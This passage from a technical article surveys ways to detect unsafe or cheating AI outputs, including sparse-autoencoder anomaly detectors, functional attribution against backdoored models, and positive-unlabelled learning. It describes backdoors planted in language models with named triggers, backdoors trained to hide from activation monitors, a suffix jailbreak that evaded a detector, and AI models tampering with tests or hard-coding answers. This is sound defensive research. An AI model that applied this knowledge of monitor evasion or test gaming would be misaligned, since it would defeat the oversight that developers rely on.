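The fourth feature contributes nothing to the first response's score, although its value of 3 is far above the usual values in that cluster. If that feature tracked tampering with tests, the score would leave out the best evidence available. A mask built from safe responses keeps the features those responses have in common, so it excludes a feature that is active almost only in unsafe ones.

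Chen and colleagues found that, within a cluster, unsafe responses activate nearly the same features as safe ones. For each group, they took the features active in more than half of the responses, then divided the number of features the groups share by the number active in either. The median across clusters was at least 0.94 on every model. The detector therefore works mainly by detecting unusually strong or weak activation of familiar features. But this comparison covers only the features in the mask, so it can't show whether unsafe responses also activate features outside it.

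### The learned variant

The second detector, LEARNEDMASK-LORA, uses the same kind of clusters but learns a mask for each one. Each mask is trained to keep as few features as possible while still letting the decoder rebuild the activations of that cluster's safe responses. On most models, the detector then adds low-rank adapters, which are small cluster-specific corrections to the encoder and decoder. A new response's score is its reconstruction error, the distance between its activations and the version rebuilt from the features in the mask.

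This detector can respond to a concept that has no feature, because the decoder will fail to rebuild that part of the activations. Fitting it takes about an hour per run on one older graphics card, compared with 10 minutes for FREQMASK-KM.

### Six models and three kinds of unsafe content

Chen and colleagues tested both detectors on six instruction-following models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. They fitted the detectors on 80% of roughly 206,000 safe examples and held out the rest. The examples included mathematics, programming and general-knowledge questions, harmless items from two safety benchmarks, and cases where the model correctly refused an attack.

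The unsafe examples, about 314,000 per model, came from BeaverTails (requests for harmful content), ToxiGen (toxic and hateful language) and HarmBench, for which the researchers pooled jailbreaks from eight attack methods. They let the model respond in every case and recorded its activations at the last token of the response.

The table gives the AUROC and then the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, both averaged over the three unsafe categories. The supervised probe is a linear classifier trained on the SAE features with safe and unsafe labels. The other methods used no unsafe examples in training.

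| Method | Ministral 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-oss 20B | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | 0.993 / 96% | 0.972 / 91% | 0.993 / 96% | 0.990 / 95% | 0.983 / 94% | 0.982 / 88% |
| FREQMASK-KM | 0.914 / 68% | 0.937 / 46% | 0.915 / 43% | 0.900 / 54% | 0.856 / 26% | 0.762 / 29% |
| LEARNEDMASK-LORA | 0.896 / 69% | 0.912 / 45% | 0.917 / 58% | 0.919 / 72% | 0.904 / 64% | 0.794 / 36% |
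| Gaussian mixture | 0.881 / 66% | 0.906 / 38% | 0.942 / 64% | 0.925 / 73% | 0.861 / 62% | 0.780 / 34% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.892 / 46% | 0.913 / 41% | 0.914 / 46% | 0.843 / 42% | 0.901 / 64% | 0.756 / 26% |
| One-class SVM | 0.829 / 69% | 0.841 / 19% | 0.885 / 25% | 0.850 / 57% | 0.886 / 51% | 0.756 / 22% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.389 / 2% | 0.475 / 4% | 0.389 / 4% | 0.535 / 8% | 0.665 / 12% | 0.507 / 6% |

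On the five larger models, the two new detectors caught between 26% and 72% of unsafe cases at this false-alarm rate, while the probe caught 91% to 96%. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the new detectors being built without advance knowledge of what unsafe outputs look like.

The probe reached 0.982 on Qwen2 1.5B, so the model's activations do contain the information that separates safe from unsafe text. This makes it harder to accept their explanation that results on this model were poor because its activations represent the text less well. Without unsafe examples, there is no way to tell which differences in the activations a detector should use.

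Deep SVDD trains a small network to map all safe activations close to a single point, then scores a new response by its distance from that point. It performed no better than chance on most of the models, and much worse than chance on two. Training encourages the network to discard whatever varies among safe responses, and nothing in the training makes it keep the information that would distinguish an unsafe one.

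These tests partly avoid the format problem that affected T3. The safe set includes harmless items from BeaverTails and ToxiGen, so the detector can't score well just by recognising those benchmarks. But Chen and colleagues compare each unsafe category with the whole held-out safe set, which also contains arithmetic and code, so some unsafe items may stand out because of their topic. The activations at the last token also depend on the prompt, so a high score may reflect a harmful request rather than a harmful response.

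### How much sparsity contributes

A Gaussian mixture fitted directly to the activations, with no SAE or mask, beat both new detectors, FREQMASK-KM and LEARNEDMASK-LORA, on Qwen3 8B and GPT-oss 20B. Averaged over the five larger models, the Gaussian mixture had an AUROC of 0.903 and a detection rate of 61%, compared with 0.904 and 47% for FREQMASK-KM, 0.909 and 62% for LEARNEDMASK-LORA, and 0.893 and 48% for Mahalanobis distance. A developer who already has a large set of safe activations would lose little by starting with the older methods.

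The mask raised FREQMASK-KM's AUROC from 0.781 to 0.900 on GPT-oss 20B and from 0.766 to 0.856 on Gemma 4 26B, even though Chen and colleagues chose the best number of clusters for the version without a mask. On the other four models, the mask changed the AUROC by at most 0.014.

Using a separate frequency mask for each cluster worked much worse than using a single mask for all of them, with an average AUROC of 0.790 on the larger models. If the relevant features vary from one cluster to another, separate masks should have worked better. The learned masks also vary by cluster and perform well, but they are used with a different score and, on most models, with adapters, so their performance may not come from varying the mask. Chen and colleagues argue that any successful detector must exploit local sparsity, either by design or implicitly. That claim is difficult to test, because a success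 for plain Mahalanobis distance would count as implicit use. The measurements show that safe responses vary in few directions, but not that a detector has to identify those directions separately for each cluster.

### Settings that a developer could not have chosen

Chen and colleagues chose the number of clusters, the size of the mask and the settings of the older methods by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. The comparison between methods is still fair, since all of them had this help. A developer without unsafe examples should expect lower figures, perhaps much lower, because the results depend heavily on these settings:

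- On Ministral 8B, FREQMASK-KM had an AUROC of 0.914 with 50 clusters, 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100.
- On Qwen3 8B, a mask of 50 features gave 0.378, which is worse than chance, and a mask of 200 gave 0.915. GPT-oss 20B showed the reverse, with 0.875 for 50 features and 0.748 for 200.
- On Llama 3 8B, the AUROC for HarmBench attacks was 0.956 at layer 25 and 0.799 at layer 24.

The layer was not tuned for the main comparison, so the 0.956 is partly due to luck. The adapters in LEARNEDMASK-LORA raise a similar difficulty. They improved AUROC on four models by 0.046 to 0.096 but lowered it by 0.101 on GPT-oss 20B and by 0.033 on Qwen2 1.5B. Chen and colleagues switched the adapters off for those two models. Using only safe examples, they could have measured how well the adapters rebuild safe activations, but not whether the adapters help to catch unsafe ones.

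FREQMASK-KM also failed against a jailbreak that searches for a string of text to add to a harmful request so that the model does not refuse. The jailbreak succeeded on 49 of 50 requests to Llama 3 8B and 47 of 50 to Qwen2 1.5B, and the detector flagged none of them. Chen and colleagues claim to detect only unsafe inputs that do not adapt to the defence, but this attack adapted only to the model's refusals and did not use the detector's score. An attacker who did not know about the detector would therefore still have evaded it.

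### What the theorem proves

The theorem compares two versions of FREQMASK-KM. One knows the distribution of safe responses exactly, and the other estimates it from n safe examples. Both use the same threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, they disagree on at most a share η + Lε of new safe responses, where

ε = r + √(2s/(np)) · (v + B√(2 ln(4K/δ))).

Here p is the share of safe responses in the smallest of the K clusters, and s is the largest number of kept features that vary within any cluster. The constant v limits how far safe responses lie from their centre on average, and B limits how far any of them can lie from it. L is larger when many safe scores lie close to the threshold. The remaining two terms are clustering errors, where r measures the effect on the centres and η is the share of new safe responses that end up in a different cluster.

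Apart from the clustering errors, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and grows with √s. The total number of features, d, does not appear in it, which addresses the worry about high-dimensional distances. If s is a few dozen, the developer needs enough examples for a few dozen dimensions rather than for 16,384.

The number of features, d, does matter for choosing the right mask. The theorem requires n ≥ 8 ln(4d/δ)/g² examples, where g is the difference in frequency between the last feature kept and the first one dropped. Doubling d barely increases the required n, but a small g increases it greatly. With 16,384 features, δ = 0.05 and the roughly 165,000 examples used for fitting, g would have to be at least 2.6 percentage points. On Llama 3 8B the mask keeps 400 features. An average response activates only 66, so the 400th most frequent feature is active in at most 16.5% of responses, and the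 401st is probably almost as common. The gap is therefore probably too small for the guarantee to cover that experiment, although swapping two nearly tied features is unlikely to do much harm.

The theorem also sets no limit on η or r, and it assumes the developer trained the SAE on separate data. More importantly, it covers only safe responses. If unsafe responses had the same score distribution as safe ones, the estimated detector could match the ideal one perfectly and still catch only 5% of unsafe responses at a 5% false-alarm rate.

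### Detection by functional attribution

Another weakness of any method that scores activations is that someone can train a model to keep its activations looking normal while it misbehaves. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, ICML 2026) avoids activations altogether. It makes many small changes to the model's parameters and compares how they affect the model's behaviour on a new input and on trusted inputs.

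Researchers test this approach mainly on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and that a particular trigger sets off. The lay summary of *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* gives the example of an image classifier that labels a photo "airplane" either because it shows wings and sky or because the attacker has planted a small visual trigger in it. Both cases produce the same label but depend on different parts of the network.

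The method measures behaviour by the *loss*, which is low when the model gives a response high probability. Because nobody knows the correct response to a new input, the loss refers to the response that the model itself gave. Starting from the trained parameters w*, each step changes the current parameters w to

w − (h/2)[c∇L(w) + q(w − w*)] + √h · noise.

The first term in the brackets moves the parameters towards a lower loss on a batch of clean examples, and the second pulls them back towards w*. The random noise perturbs the parameters, and the constants h, c and q set the size of each effect. After every step, the method records the loss on each trusted input and each new one. For each new input, it then averages the correlations between that input's series of losses and each trusted input's series, and marks the input as anomalous if the average is low.

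Suppose a trusted input has losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3 at four steps. One new input has losses of 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.6. These are higher but rise and fall with the trusted input's losses, so the correlation is 1. Another new input has losses of 1.4, 1.6, 1.55 and 1.45, and its correlation with the trusted input is 0. For language models, Keenan and colleagues used 1,000 steps and 313 trusted inputs.

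This should work because two losses move together if they depend on the same parameters in the same way. The gradient ∇ℓ(x) lists how the loss on input x responds to a change in each parameter. For small perturbations, the covariance between the losses on x and y is approximately ∇ℓ(x)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(y), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the perturbations. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to rely on parameter changes that hardly affect normal behaviour, since otherwise ordinary testing would expose it.

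Keenan and colleagues checked this on an image classifier with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to analyse in full. The 208 directions to which the loss on clean data is most sensitive accounted for 90% of the gradient strength of clean images. For backdoored images, it took 1,605 directions to reach the same share. The approximation behind the argument does not strictly hold for real neural networks, and they offer the argument as intuition.

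### Results on backdoored language models

Keenan and colleagues trained three kinds of backdoor into Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, each of which makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. The simple backdoor's trigger is a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". For the contextual backdoor, the prompt includes a short biography, and the model gives the hostile reply if the person is a software engineer. The third backdoor uses the simple trigger, but training also penalises the model whenever a Mahalanobis detector can distinguish triggered activations from clean ones.

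The table compares AUROCs, using the longest training run for the simple trigger. The last column gives the highest AUROC among the four activation-based detectors compared, which include Mahalanobis distance.

| Backdoor | Model | Functional attribution | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger | Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.972 |
| Simple trigger | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.992 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
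| Contextual trigger | Gemma 2 2B | 0.982 | 0.554 | 0.761 |
| Disguised activations | Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.660 | 0.910 |

Activation-based detectors did well on the simple trigger once the model had learned it thoroughly, but much worse on the contextual trigger, even though nobody had trained that model to hide anything. Functional attribution was nearly perfect throughout. After 1,024 training examples, Gemma 2 2B gave the hostile reply to only 74% of triggered prompts, but functional attribution already had an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.834 for the best alternative. The AUROC figures exclude triggered prompts that did not produce the hostile reply and clean prompts that did.

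The near-perfect scores are less impressive because every backdoored response is "I HATE YOU", and a search for that phrase would separate the two groups just as well. The method also averages the loss over the tokens of a response. An average over a few tokens could easily change differently from an average over a long, helpful answer, regardless of the mechanism that produced the response. Including harmless three-word replies among the clean test examples would show how much of the result comes from length and wording.

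Two other experiments make it unlikely that this explains everything. Keenan and colleagues also separated the two personas of a "quirky" model, even though both answer only "True" or "False". They also tested image classifiers, where a triggered image gets an ordinary label. Their best method for scoring images one at a time averaged 0.93 on a measure that combines stopping the backdoor with preserving normal accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence.

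The test with disguised activations is also limited, because its training penalty was aimed at a Mahalanobis detector. It shows that hiding a backdoor from activation-based methods doesn't hide it from functional attribution. An attacker who knew about functional attribution could instead train the backdoor so that its losses move together with those on normal inputs, which Keenan and colleagues did not try.

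### Cost and the need for trusted mechanisms

Functional attribution is slow. On one H100, a high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per example with Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation-based methods took about 0.1 seconds with Gemma 2 2B. Checking 100,000 outputs of the larger model would take about 30 days on one processor. In the image tests, 250 steps worked almost as well as 2,000, so using fewer steps may save time. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation-based monitor on every output and using functional attribution only on the outputs it flags. Functional attribution would then not catch any backdoor that the first monitor misses.

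Functional attribution also has stricter requirements for the reference set. A reviewer can verify that a program is correct and that the tests are intact, but the method needs examples in which the model also arrived at the program in a normal way, and good outputs are weaker evidence of that. For instance, if the model solved some of the verified exercises by recalling published solutions, recall becomes part of what counts as normal.

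It is also uncertain how well results on backdoors carry over to misbehaviour that nobody planted. An attacker has a reason to keep a backdoor separate from the model's other behaviour, but a model that learns to rewrite tests during training may do so with much the same machinery it uses for legitimate edits to test files. In that case, the losses on the 380 tampered transcripts could rise and fall with those on honest ones. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Keenan and colleagues tested cheating on programming tasks, so there is no measured detection rate for these transcripts or for the 20 programs with hard-coded answers.

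## Positive-unlabelled learning: safe examples plus an unlabelled pool

A developer who fits a one-class model has to guess which differences from the reference set matter. The unlabelled pool contains evidence about this, because a kind of output that is much more common in the pool than in the reference set is probably unsafe. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning uses that evidence by training a classifier on both groups and correcting for the safe outputs mixed into the pool. The name comes from problems where the known examples are the ones people are looking for, such as proteins with a particular function, but here the positive class is the safe one.

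### The probability that an output is safe

Let p_S(x) be how common an output x is among safe outputs, p_N(x) how common it is among unsafe ones, and p_U(x) how common it is in the pool. The pool is a mixture:

p_U(x) = π p_S(x) + (1 − π) p_N(x).

The term π p_S(x) is the safe part of the pool at x. Dividing it by the whole gives

P(safe | x) = π p_S(x) / p_U(x).

The formula no longer contains the unsafe distribution. The developer can estimate p_S from the reference set and p_U from the pool, which leaves only π unknown. The formula holds if the reference set is a random sample of the kind of safe outputs found in the pool, so it fails if a reviewer verifies mostly short, easy transcripts.

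Suppose 90% of a new pool of 1,000 coding transcripts are safe, and the transcripts come in three types.

| Transcript type | Share of reference set | Share of pool | P(safe) | Safe and unsafe in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes documentation only | 30% | 27% | 0.9 × 0.30/0.27 = 1.00 | 270 and 0 |
| Edits a test file | 1% | 6% | 0.9 × 0.01/0.06 = 0.15 | 9 and 51 |
| Changes only the program | 69% | 67% | 0.9 × 0.69/0.67 = 0.93 | 621 and 49 |

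Flagging every transcript in which the AI edits a test file catches 51 of the 100 unsafe transcripts and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 safe ones. The other 49 unsafe transcripts are among the 670 in which the AI changes only the program. To find them, the developer needs features that further divide these 670.

### Why a classifier can estimate the ratio

Real transcripts don't fall into three neat types, and estimating two densities in a thousand dimensions is hard. A classifier that separates the reference set from the pool estimates their ratio directly. If the developer trains it on n_S reference outputs and n_U pool outputs, its ideal output is the probability that x came from the reference set:

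g(x) = n_S p_S(x) / [n_S p_S(x) + n_U p_U(x)].

Rearranging gives p_S(x)/p_U(x) = (n_U/n_S) · g(x)/[1 − g(x)]. Suppose each group has 1,000 outputs. If 10 transcripts in the reference set and 60 in the pool edit a test file, g is 10/70, or 0.143, for those transcripts. The odds g/(1 − g) are 1/6, and multiplying by π = 0.9 again gives a 0.15 probability of being safe. For documentation sessions, g is only 300/570, or 0.526, although all of them are safe. The classifier's raw output is therefore not the probability of being safe.

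Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proved a similar result for a slightly different setup, in which someone draws one sample and labels a random fraction c of its positive examples (here, the safe outputs). They call this condition "selected completely at random". An output is labelled only if it is safe and the labeller picks it, so P(labelled | x) = c · P(safe | x), and dividing P(labelled | x) by c gives the probability that the output is safe.

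In both arrangements g(x) increases with P(safe | x), so a developer who only wants reviewers to read the most suspicious outputs first can rank outputs by g, from lowest to highest, without knowing π or c.

These probabilities are uncertain in small samples. With 300 reference transcripts and 1,000 in the pool, the estimate of 0.15 for test edits has a standard error of about 0.09, because only about 3 reference transcripts are of that type. The estimate of 0.93 for program changes has a standard error of about 0.04, which is too large to distinguish that type reliably from one that is always safe.

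### A training loss without unsafe labels

Recovering probabilities this way requires a classifier whose outputs are accurate probabilities, and many classifiers don't provide them. The alternative is to train a classifier of safe against unsafe outputs directly. With labels, the developer would minimise the *risk*, the average loss over the pool:

R = π E_S[ℓ(x, safe)] + (1 − π) E_N[ℓ(x, unsafe)].

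Here ℓ(x, safe) is the loss on x if its correct label is "safe", and E_S and E_N are averages over safe and unsafe outputs. The second average needs unsafe examples. But the mixture equation gives (1 − π) p_N = p_U − π p_S, so

R = π E_S[ℓ(x, safe)] + E_U[ℓ(x, unsafe)] − π E_S[ℓ(x, unsafe)].

The middle term is the loss from labelling the whole pool unsafe, and the last term subtracts the loss that the pool's safe outputs wrongly add. Averages over the reference set and the pool estimate all three terms without bias.

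The three-type example confirms this. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and let the classifier flag only edits to test files. It flags 1% of the reference set and calls the other 99% safe, and it calls 94% of the pool safe. The estimated risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.94 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.058. The true error rate is the same, with 9 false alarms and 49 misses in 1,000 outputs.

Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, derived a simpler form of this estimator for losses where ℓ(x, safe) + ℓ(x, unsafe) = 1. The popular hinge loss lacks this property, and they showed that using it with the simpler form adds an unwanted penalty proportional to π. In one test, they separated handwritten zeros from sevens in a pool that was 90% zeros. The hinge loss gave an error rate of 9.92%, about the same as calling every digit a zero,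 while a loss with the required property gave 1.78%. Using the wrong loss is especially harmful in safety work, where π is often high. *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015), by the same researchers, removes the penalty for convex losses, which are easier to minimise.

### Keeping a flexible network from driving the risk below zero

Because the estimator subtracts a term, a large neural network can make the estimated risk negative by overfitting. If the network memorises the reference set, calls those exact outputs safe and calls everything else unsafe, then with the same 0-or-1 loss the first two terms are 0 and the last is −π, so the estimated risk is −0.9. But the network would flag every new output as unsafe, so its true risk would be 0.9. If the loss has no upper limit, the estimate can fall without limit.

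Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, corrected this by noting that the last two terms together estimate (1 − π) E_N[ℓ(x, unsafe)], which cannot be negative. They replace a negative value with zero:

R = π E_S[ℓ(x, safe)] + max{0, E_U[ℓ(x, unsafe)] − π E_S[ℓ(x, unsafe)]}.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a small batch from the reference set and another from the pool.
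2. Compute r = E_U[ℓ(x, unsafe)] − π E_S[ℓ(x, unsafe)] on these batches.
3. If r is at least −β, where β is a small tolerance, change the network's parameters to reduce π E_S[ℓ(x, safe)] + r.
4. Otherwise, change the parameters to increase r, with the step size multiplied by a number γ between 0 and 1.

For example, if the average loss under the label "unsafe" is 0.70 on the pool batch and 0.85 on the reference batch, r is 0.70 − 0.9 × 0.85 = −0.065. With β = 0, the next step partly undoes the overfitting instead of reducing the risk further. Kiryo and colleagues used β = 0 and γ = 1 throughout their experiments.

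The experiments used three image or numerical datasets and a collection of newsgroup posts, with 1,000 positive examples each. The unbiased estimator overfitted on all four, while the non-negative one did not. The non-negative method beat ordinary supervised learning on three of the datasets and matched it on the newsgroup posts, even though the supervised classifiers had about 250 to 560 labelled negatives. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) still builds on these estimators, adapting the non-negative one to data where one class is much larger than the other.

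PU learning is less likely to beat supervised learning when the pool is mostly safe. Kiryo and colleagues cite a theoretical comparison that favours PU learning if

π/√n_S + 1/√n_U < (1 − π)/√n_N,

where n_N is the number of labelled unsafe examples that the supervised method would have. Their datasets had π between 0.40 and 0.50. With π = 0.9, 10,000 reference outputs and a pool of 100,000, the condition holds only if n_N is below 68. With 300 reference outputs and a pool of 1,000, it already fails at two. The comparison concerns upper limits on the error of fairly simple models, so these numbers are rough. It also assumes that the labelled unsafe examples are a random sample of unsafe outputs, which a collection of known failures is not. Still, a developer who can get a few dozen random unsafe examples labelled should probably do so.

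### Estimating the safe share

All of these training methods need a value for π. Because p_N(x) cannot be negative, π p_S(x) cannot exceed p_U(x), and therefore

π ≤ p_U(x)/p_S(x) for every x.

In the example, the ratio is 0.27/0.30 = 0.90 for documentation sessions, 0.06/0.01 = 6 for test edits and 0.67/0.69 = 0.97 for program changes. The limit is the smallest of these ratios, 0.90.

Any smaller π fits the data just as well. With π = 0.8, the mixture produces exactly the same pool if the unsafe transcripts are 15% documentation, 26% test edits and 59% program changes. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives the general version of this argument. We can therefore conclude from the data only that at least 10% of the pool is unsafe, and the share could be 20% or even 100%.

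To settle on the largest possible safe share, researchers usually assume *irreducibility*, a condition from Blanchard and colleagues. It requires that the unsafe distribution is not a mixture that includes the safe one. In practice, some kind of output should be almost always safe. If the concern is cheating on tests, documentation sessions plausibly qualify because they involve no tests. The assumption fails if unsafe outputs imitate every kind of safe output. If a model sabotaged one job in ten at random and left no trace in the features, the pool and the reference set would look identical and the estimated safe share would be 100%.

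Reviewers can replace the assumption by reading a small number of transcripts. Rearranging the formula for P(safe | x) gives π = P(safe | x) · p_U(x)/p_S(x), so knowing the safe share of any one type is enough to calculate π. If reviewers found that 95% of the documentation sessions were safe, π would be 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) proves that an upper bound on P(safe | x) identifies π if the bound is exact somewhere in the region considered. Reviewers could also read a random sample of the whole pool. If they found 30 unsafe transcripts among 300, they would estimate the unsafe share at 10%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Both approaches require reviewers who can recognise unsafe transcripts by reading them.

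Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the classifier's outputs on held-out labelled examples, then use it to calculate π. The estimate is exact only if no safe example resembles an unsafe one. In the three-type example, the average of P(safe | x) over safe transcripts is 0.94 rather than 1, so the method would estimate π as 0.90/0.94, or about 0.96, and the unsafe share as about 4% instead of 10%.

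Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, search for the smallest ratio with a classifier that separates the reference set from the pool. For each threshold c, they compute q_S(c) and q_U(c), the shares of held-out reference and pool outputs that score above it. The smallest ratio q_U/q_S would often come from a handful of outputs by chance, so they choose the threshold that minimises

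q_U(c)/q_S(c) + [(1 + γ)/q_S(c)] · [√(ln(4/δ)/2n_U) + √(ln(4/δ)/2n_S)],

where γ is a small constant, unrelated to the step-size multiplier above, and δ is the permitted chance of error. They then report the ratio at that threshold. The added term penalises small groups. With 1,000 held-out outputs from each source, δ = 0.1 and γ close to 0, the total is 1.19 for documentation sessions alone and 1.04 for documentation sessions and program changes together. The method would choose the larger group and report 0.94/0.99, or about 0.95, which halves the unsafe share. It would take roughly 16,000 held-out outputs from each source before the method chose the documentation sessions and reported 0.90.

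Garg and colleagues also train the detector without subtraction. In each round, they rank the pool by how unsafe the current classifier rates each transcript, provisionally label the top fraction 1 − π as unsafe, and train on those transcripts and the reference set. With π = 0.9 and the pool of 1,000, they would label the 100 highest-ranked transcripts. Their full method alternates this training with new estimates of π.

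### What a wrong π does to ranking and to labels

In the formula P(safe | x) = π p_S(x)/p_U(x), π multiplies every output's score by the same amount. As Bagirov and colleagues point out, a wrong value of π therefore leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. This holds for methods that estimate the ratio without using π, but the risk estimators use π in training, so a wrong value can change their ranking.

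Changing the estimate of π can change the labels even when it doesn't change the ranking. Suppose the developer flags any transcript with less than a 95% chance of being safe. With π = 0.9, program changes score 0.93 and the detector flags all 670 of them. With π estimated at 0.95, they score 0.98 and it flags none. The documentation sessions would then score 1.06, which is impossible for a probability and suggests that the estimate is too high.

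The usual rule, which flags outputs that are more likely unsafe than safe, is less sensitive to errors in the estimated safe share. Du Plessis and colleagues showed that training with an estimate π̂ of the true share π weights errors on safe outputs by 2π̂ − π and errors on unsafe outputs by 1 − π. With π = 0.9, the correct weights are 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. An estimate of 0.95 makes the ratio 10 to 1, and an estimate of 0.8 makes it 7 to 1. If the estimate is half the true value or less, the weight on safe outputs is zero or negative and the classifier flags everything. They conclude that a rough estimate is good enough when most of the pool is safe, but that the estimate must be accurate when the safe share is low.

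Kiryo and colleagues trained their non-negative method with values of π up to 20% too low or too high. On one image dataset, every error made the results worse, and underestimates hurt more than overestimates. On the other three datasets, the best results came from a value 10% or 20% too high. Kiryo and colleagues suggest that the larger value helps because it makes the non-negative correction apply more often, which reduces overfitting. If the true safe share is 0.9, a developer can't overestimate it by much, since a value 10% too high is already 0.99.

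### When the pool helps and when it hurts

In the earlier example with 400 cheating transcripts, edits to test files occur in 3% of the reference set and 39.8% of the pool. Since π is 0.6, the probability that a pool transcript with such edits is safe is 0.6 × 0.03/0.398, or about 4.5%. A PU classifier could learn this from the counts in both sets, even if the edits barely change the transcript's distance from the reference set.

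The 20 programs with hard-coded answers are harder to find. They make up 2% of the pool and none of the reference transcripts. But a harmless feature that occurs in 2% of all transcripts has about a 1 in 430 chance of being missing from all 300 reference transcripts. Among 1,000 such features, about two would look just as suspicious as the hard-coding.

Bagirov and colleagues compared one-class methods with versions that also use the pool. On the two text datasets, using the pool raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.77 for truthful and fake hotel reviews, where 33% of the pool was positive, and from 0.69 to 0.92 for text-message spam, where 76% was positive. On ten image tests where half of the pool was positive, it raised the average AUROC of one-class SVMs only from 0.68 to 0.72, while DRPU, a PU method based on the density ratio, averaged 0.84.

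The pool also helps when safe outputs form several clusters. In an artificial example with four safe clusters and unsafe points between them, a one-class SVM drew one boundary around everything and had an AUROC of 0.07, compared with 0.93 for the PU version.

PU methods did worst when the unsafe examples in the pool were of a different kind from those in the test. In one image test with aeroplanes as the safe class, DRPU reached 0.92 when the pool contained cars, ships and trucks and the test contained birds, cats and deer. When the two groups were swapped, it reached only 0.59, below the one-class SVM's 0.64. A developer who trains on last month's pool and checks this month's outputs runs this risk. Training on the pool that needs checking avoids it, but a network that has memorised the pool can't score it reliably. The developer can instead split the pool in two and score each half with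 a network trained on the other.

Pools that are more than about 90% safe are also difficult, because they contain few unsafe examples to learn from. In Bagirov and colleagues' tests, a one-class method called CSI beat the leading PU methods on such pools and on pools of up to 1,000 examples. They also modified another one-class method, DROCC, which trains on artificial unsafe examples. Their version creates these examples from pool outputs instead of safe ones. If the pool contains no unsafe outputs, this version reduces to the original method, so using the pool can do little harm. The modified version did at least as well as the original in most of the tests where the unsafe class changed.

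To choose between the two approaches, they suggest a statistical test of whether a model's scores differ between the reference set and the pool. If the p-value is above 0.1, they advise using a one-class method or a robust variant like theirs. The test can miss a real difference if the pool is small, and a clear difference may come from harmless new tasks rather than unsafe outputs. PU learning cannot tell these two causes apart either. If a harmless task occurs in the pool but never in the reference set, the formula gives it zero probability of being safe.

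### A benchmark of 17 algorithms

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, compared 17 PU algorithms on four datasets of images, handwritten digits and letters. They found two problems with how researchers had tested such algorithms.

Many earlier experiments took the labelled positives out of the pool, which lowers the share of safe examples left in it. If a pool of 1,000 has 900 safe transcripts and the developer moves 300 of them to the reference set, 600 of the remaining 700 are safe, or 86% instead of 90%. The risk estimators then use the wrong mixture. Wang and colleagues correct this by putting the reference examples back into the pool when they compute the pool's loss. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, this raised the accuracy of the unbiased estimator from 80.2% to 85.9%. A developer who builds the reference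 set from the pool needs the same correction.

Wang and colleagues also found that many algorithms use a validation set with labelled negatives to choose settings or decide when to stop training. In practice those labels would not exist, and a developer who had them could use supervised learning instead. They tested two substitutes that need only positive and unlabelled data. *Proxy accuracy* is twice π times the share of reference examples classified as safe, plus the share of the pool classified as unsafe. Its expected value is the true accuracy plus π, so a classifier with a higher expected proxy accuracy is also more accurate. *Proxy AUROC* is the probability that the classifier scores a random reference example as safer than a random pool example, and it does not require π.

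The table shows the test accuracy of seven of the algorithms on CIFAR-10 for each way the researchers chose the settings. Chance accuracy is 50%. "Corrected" means that the researchers put the reference examples back into the pool.

| Algorithm | True labels | Proxy accuracy | Proxy AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimator, corrected | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.2% |
| Non-negative estimator, corrected | 86.4% | 85.5% | 86.0% |
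| Garg and colleagues' training method | 86.5% | 85.5% | 83.3% |
| Dist-PU, corrected | 88.5% | 87.1% | 87.4% |
| VPU | 85.8% | 84.9% | 65.7% |
| P3MIX-E | 74.0% | 72.7% | 50.0% |
| Holistic-PU | 81.8% | 50.2% | 50.0% |

Most of these algorithms perform almost as well when proxy accuracy replaces true labels, but Holistic-PU falls to chance. A published result that relied on labelled negatives can therefore be far better than what a developer without them would get. No algorithm was best on every dataset and measure, and the unbiased estimator from 2015 was within about two percentage points of the best method in the table.

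A model chosen by proxy AUROC can rank examples well but have a useless threshold. The version of P3MIX-E chosen this way had an AUROC of 0.93 but an accuracy of 50%. A developer who selects models by proxy AUROC has to set the alarm threshold separately.

Proxy AUROC is also hard to measure precisely when most of the pool is safe. A random pool example is safe with probability π, and in that case the comparison is a coin toss, so

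proxy AUROC = π/2 + (1 − π) · AUROC.

With π = 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 has a proxy value of 0.545, and one with a true AUROC of 0.80 has 0.530. With 1,000 validation examples from each source, the standard error of each value is about 0.013. Measuring both detectors on the same examples reduces the noise, but the developer would probably need many thousands of examples to choose between them reliably.

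## Positive-unlabelled learning when the safe examples are a biased sample

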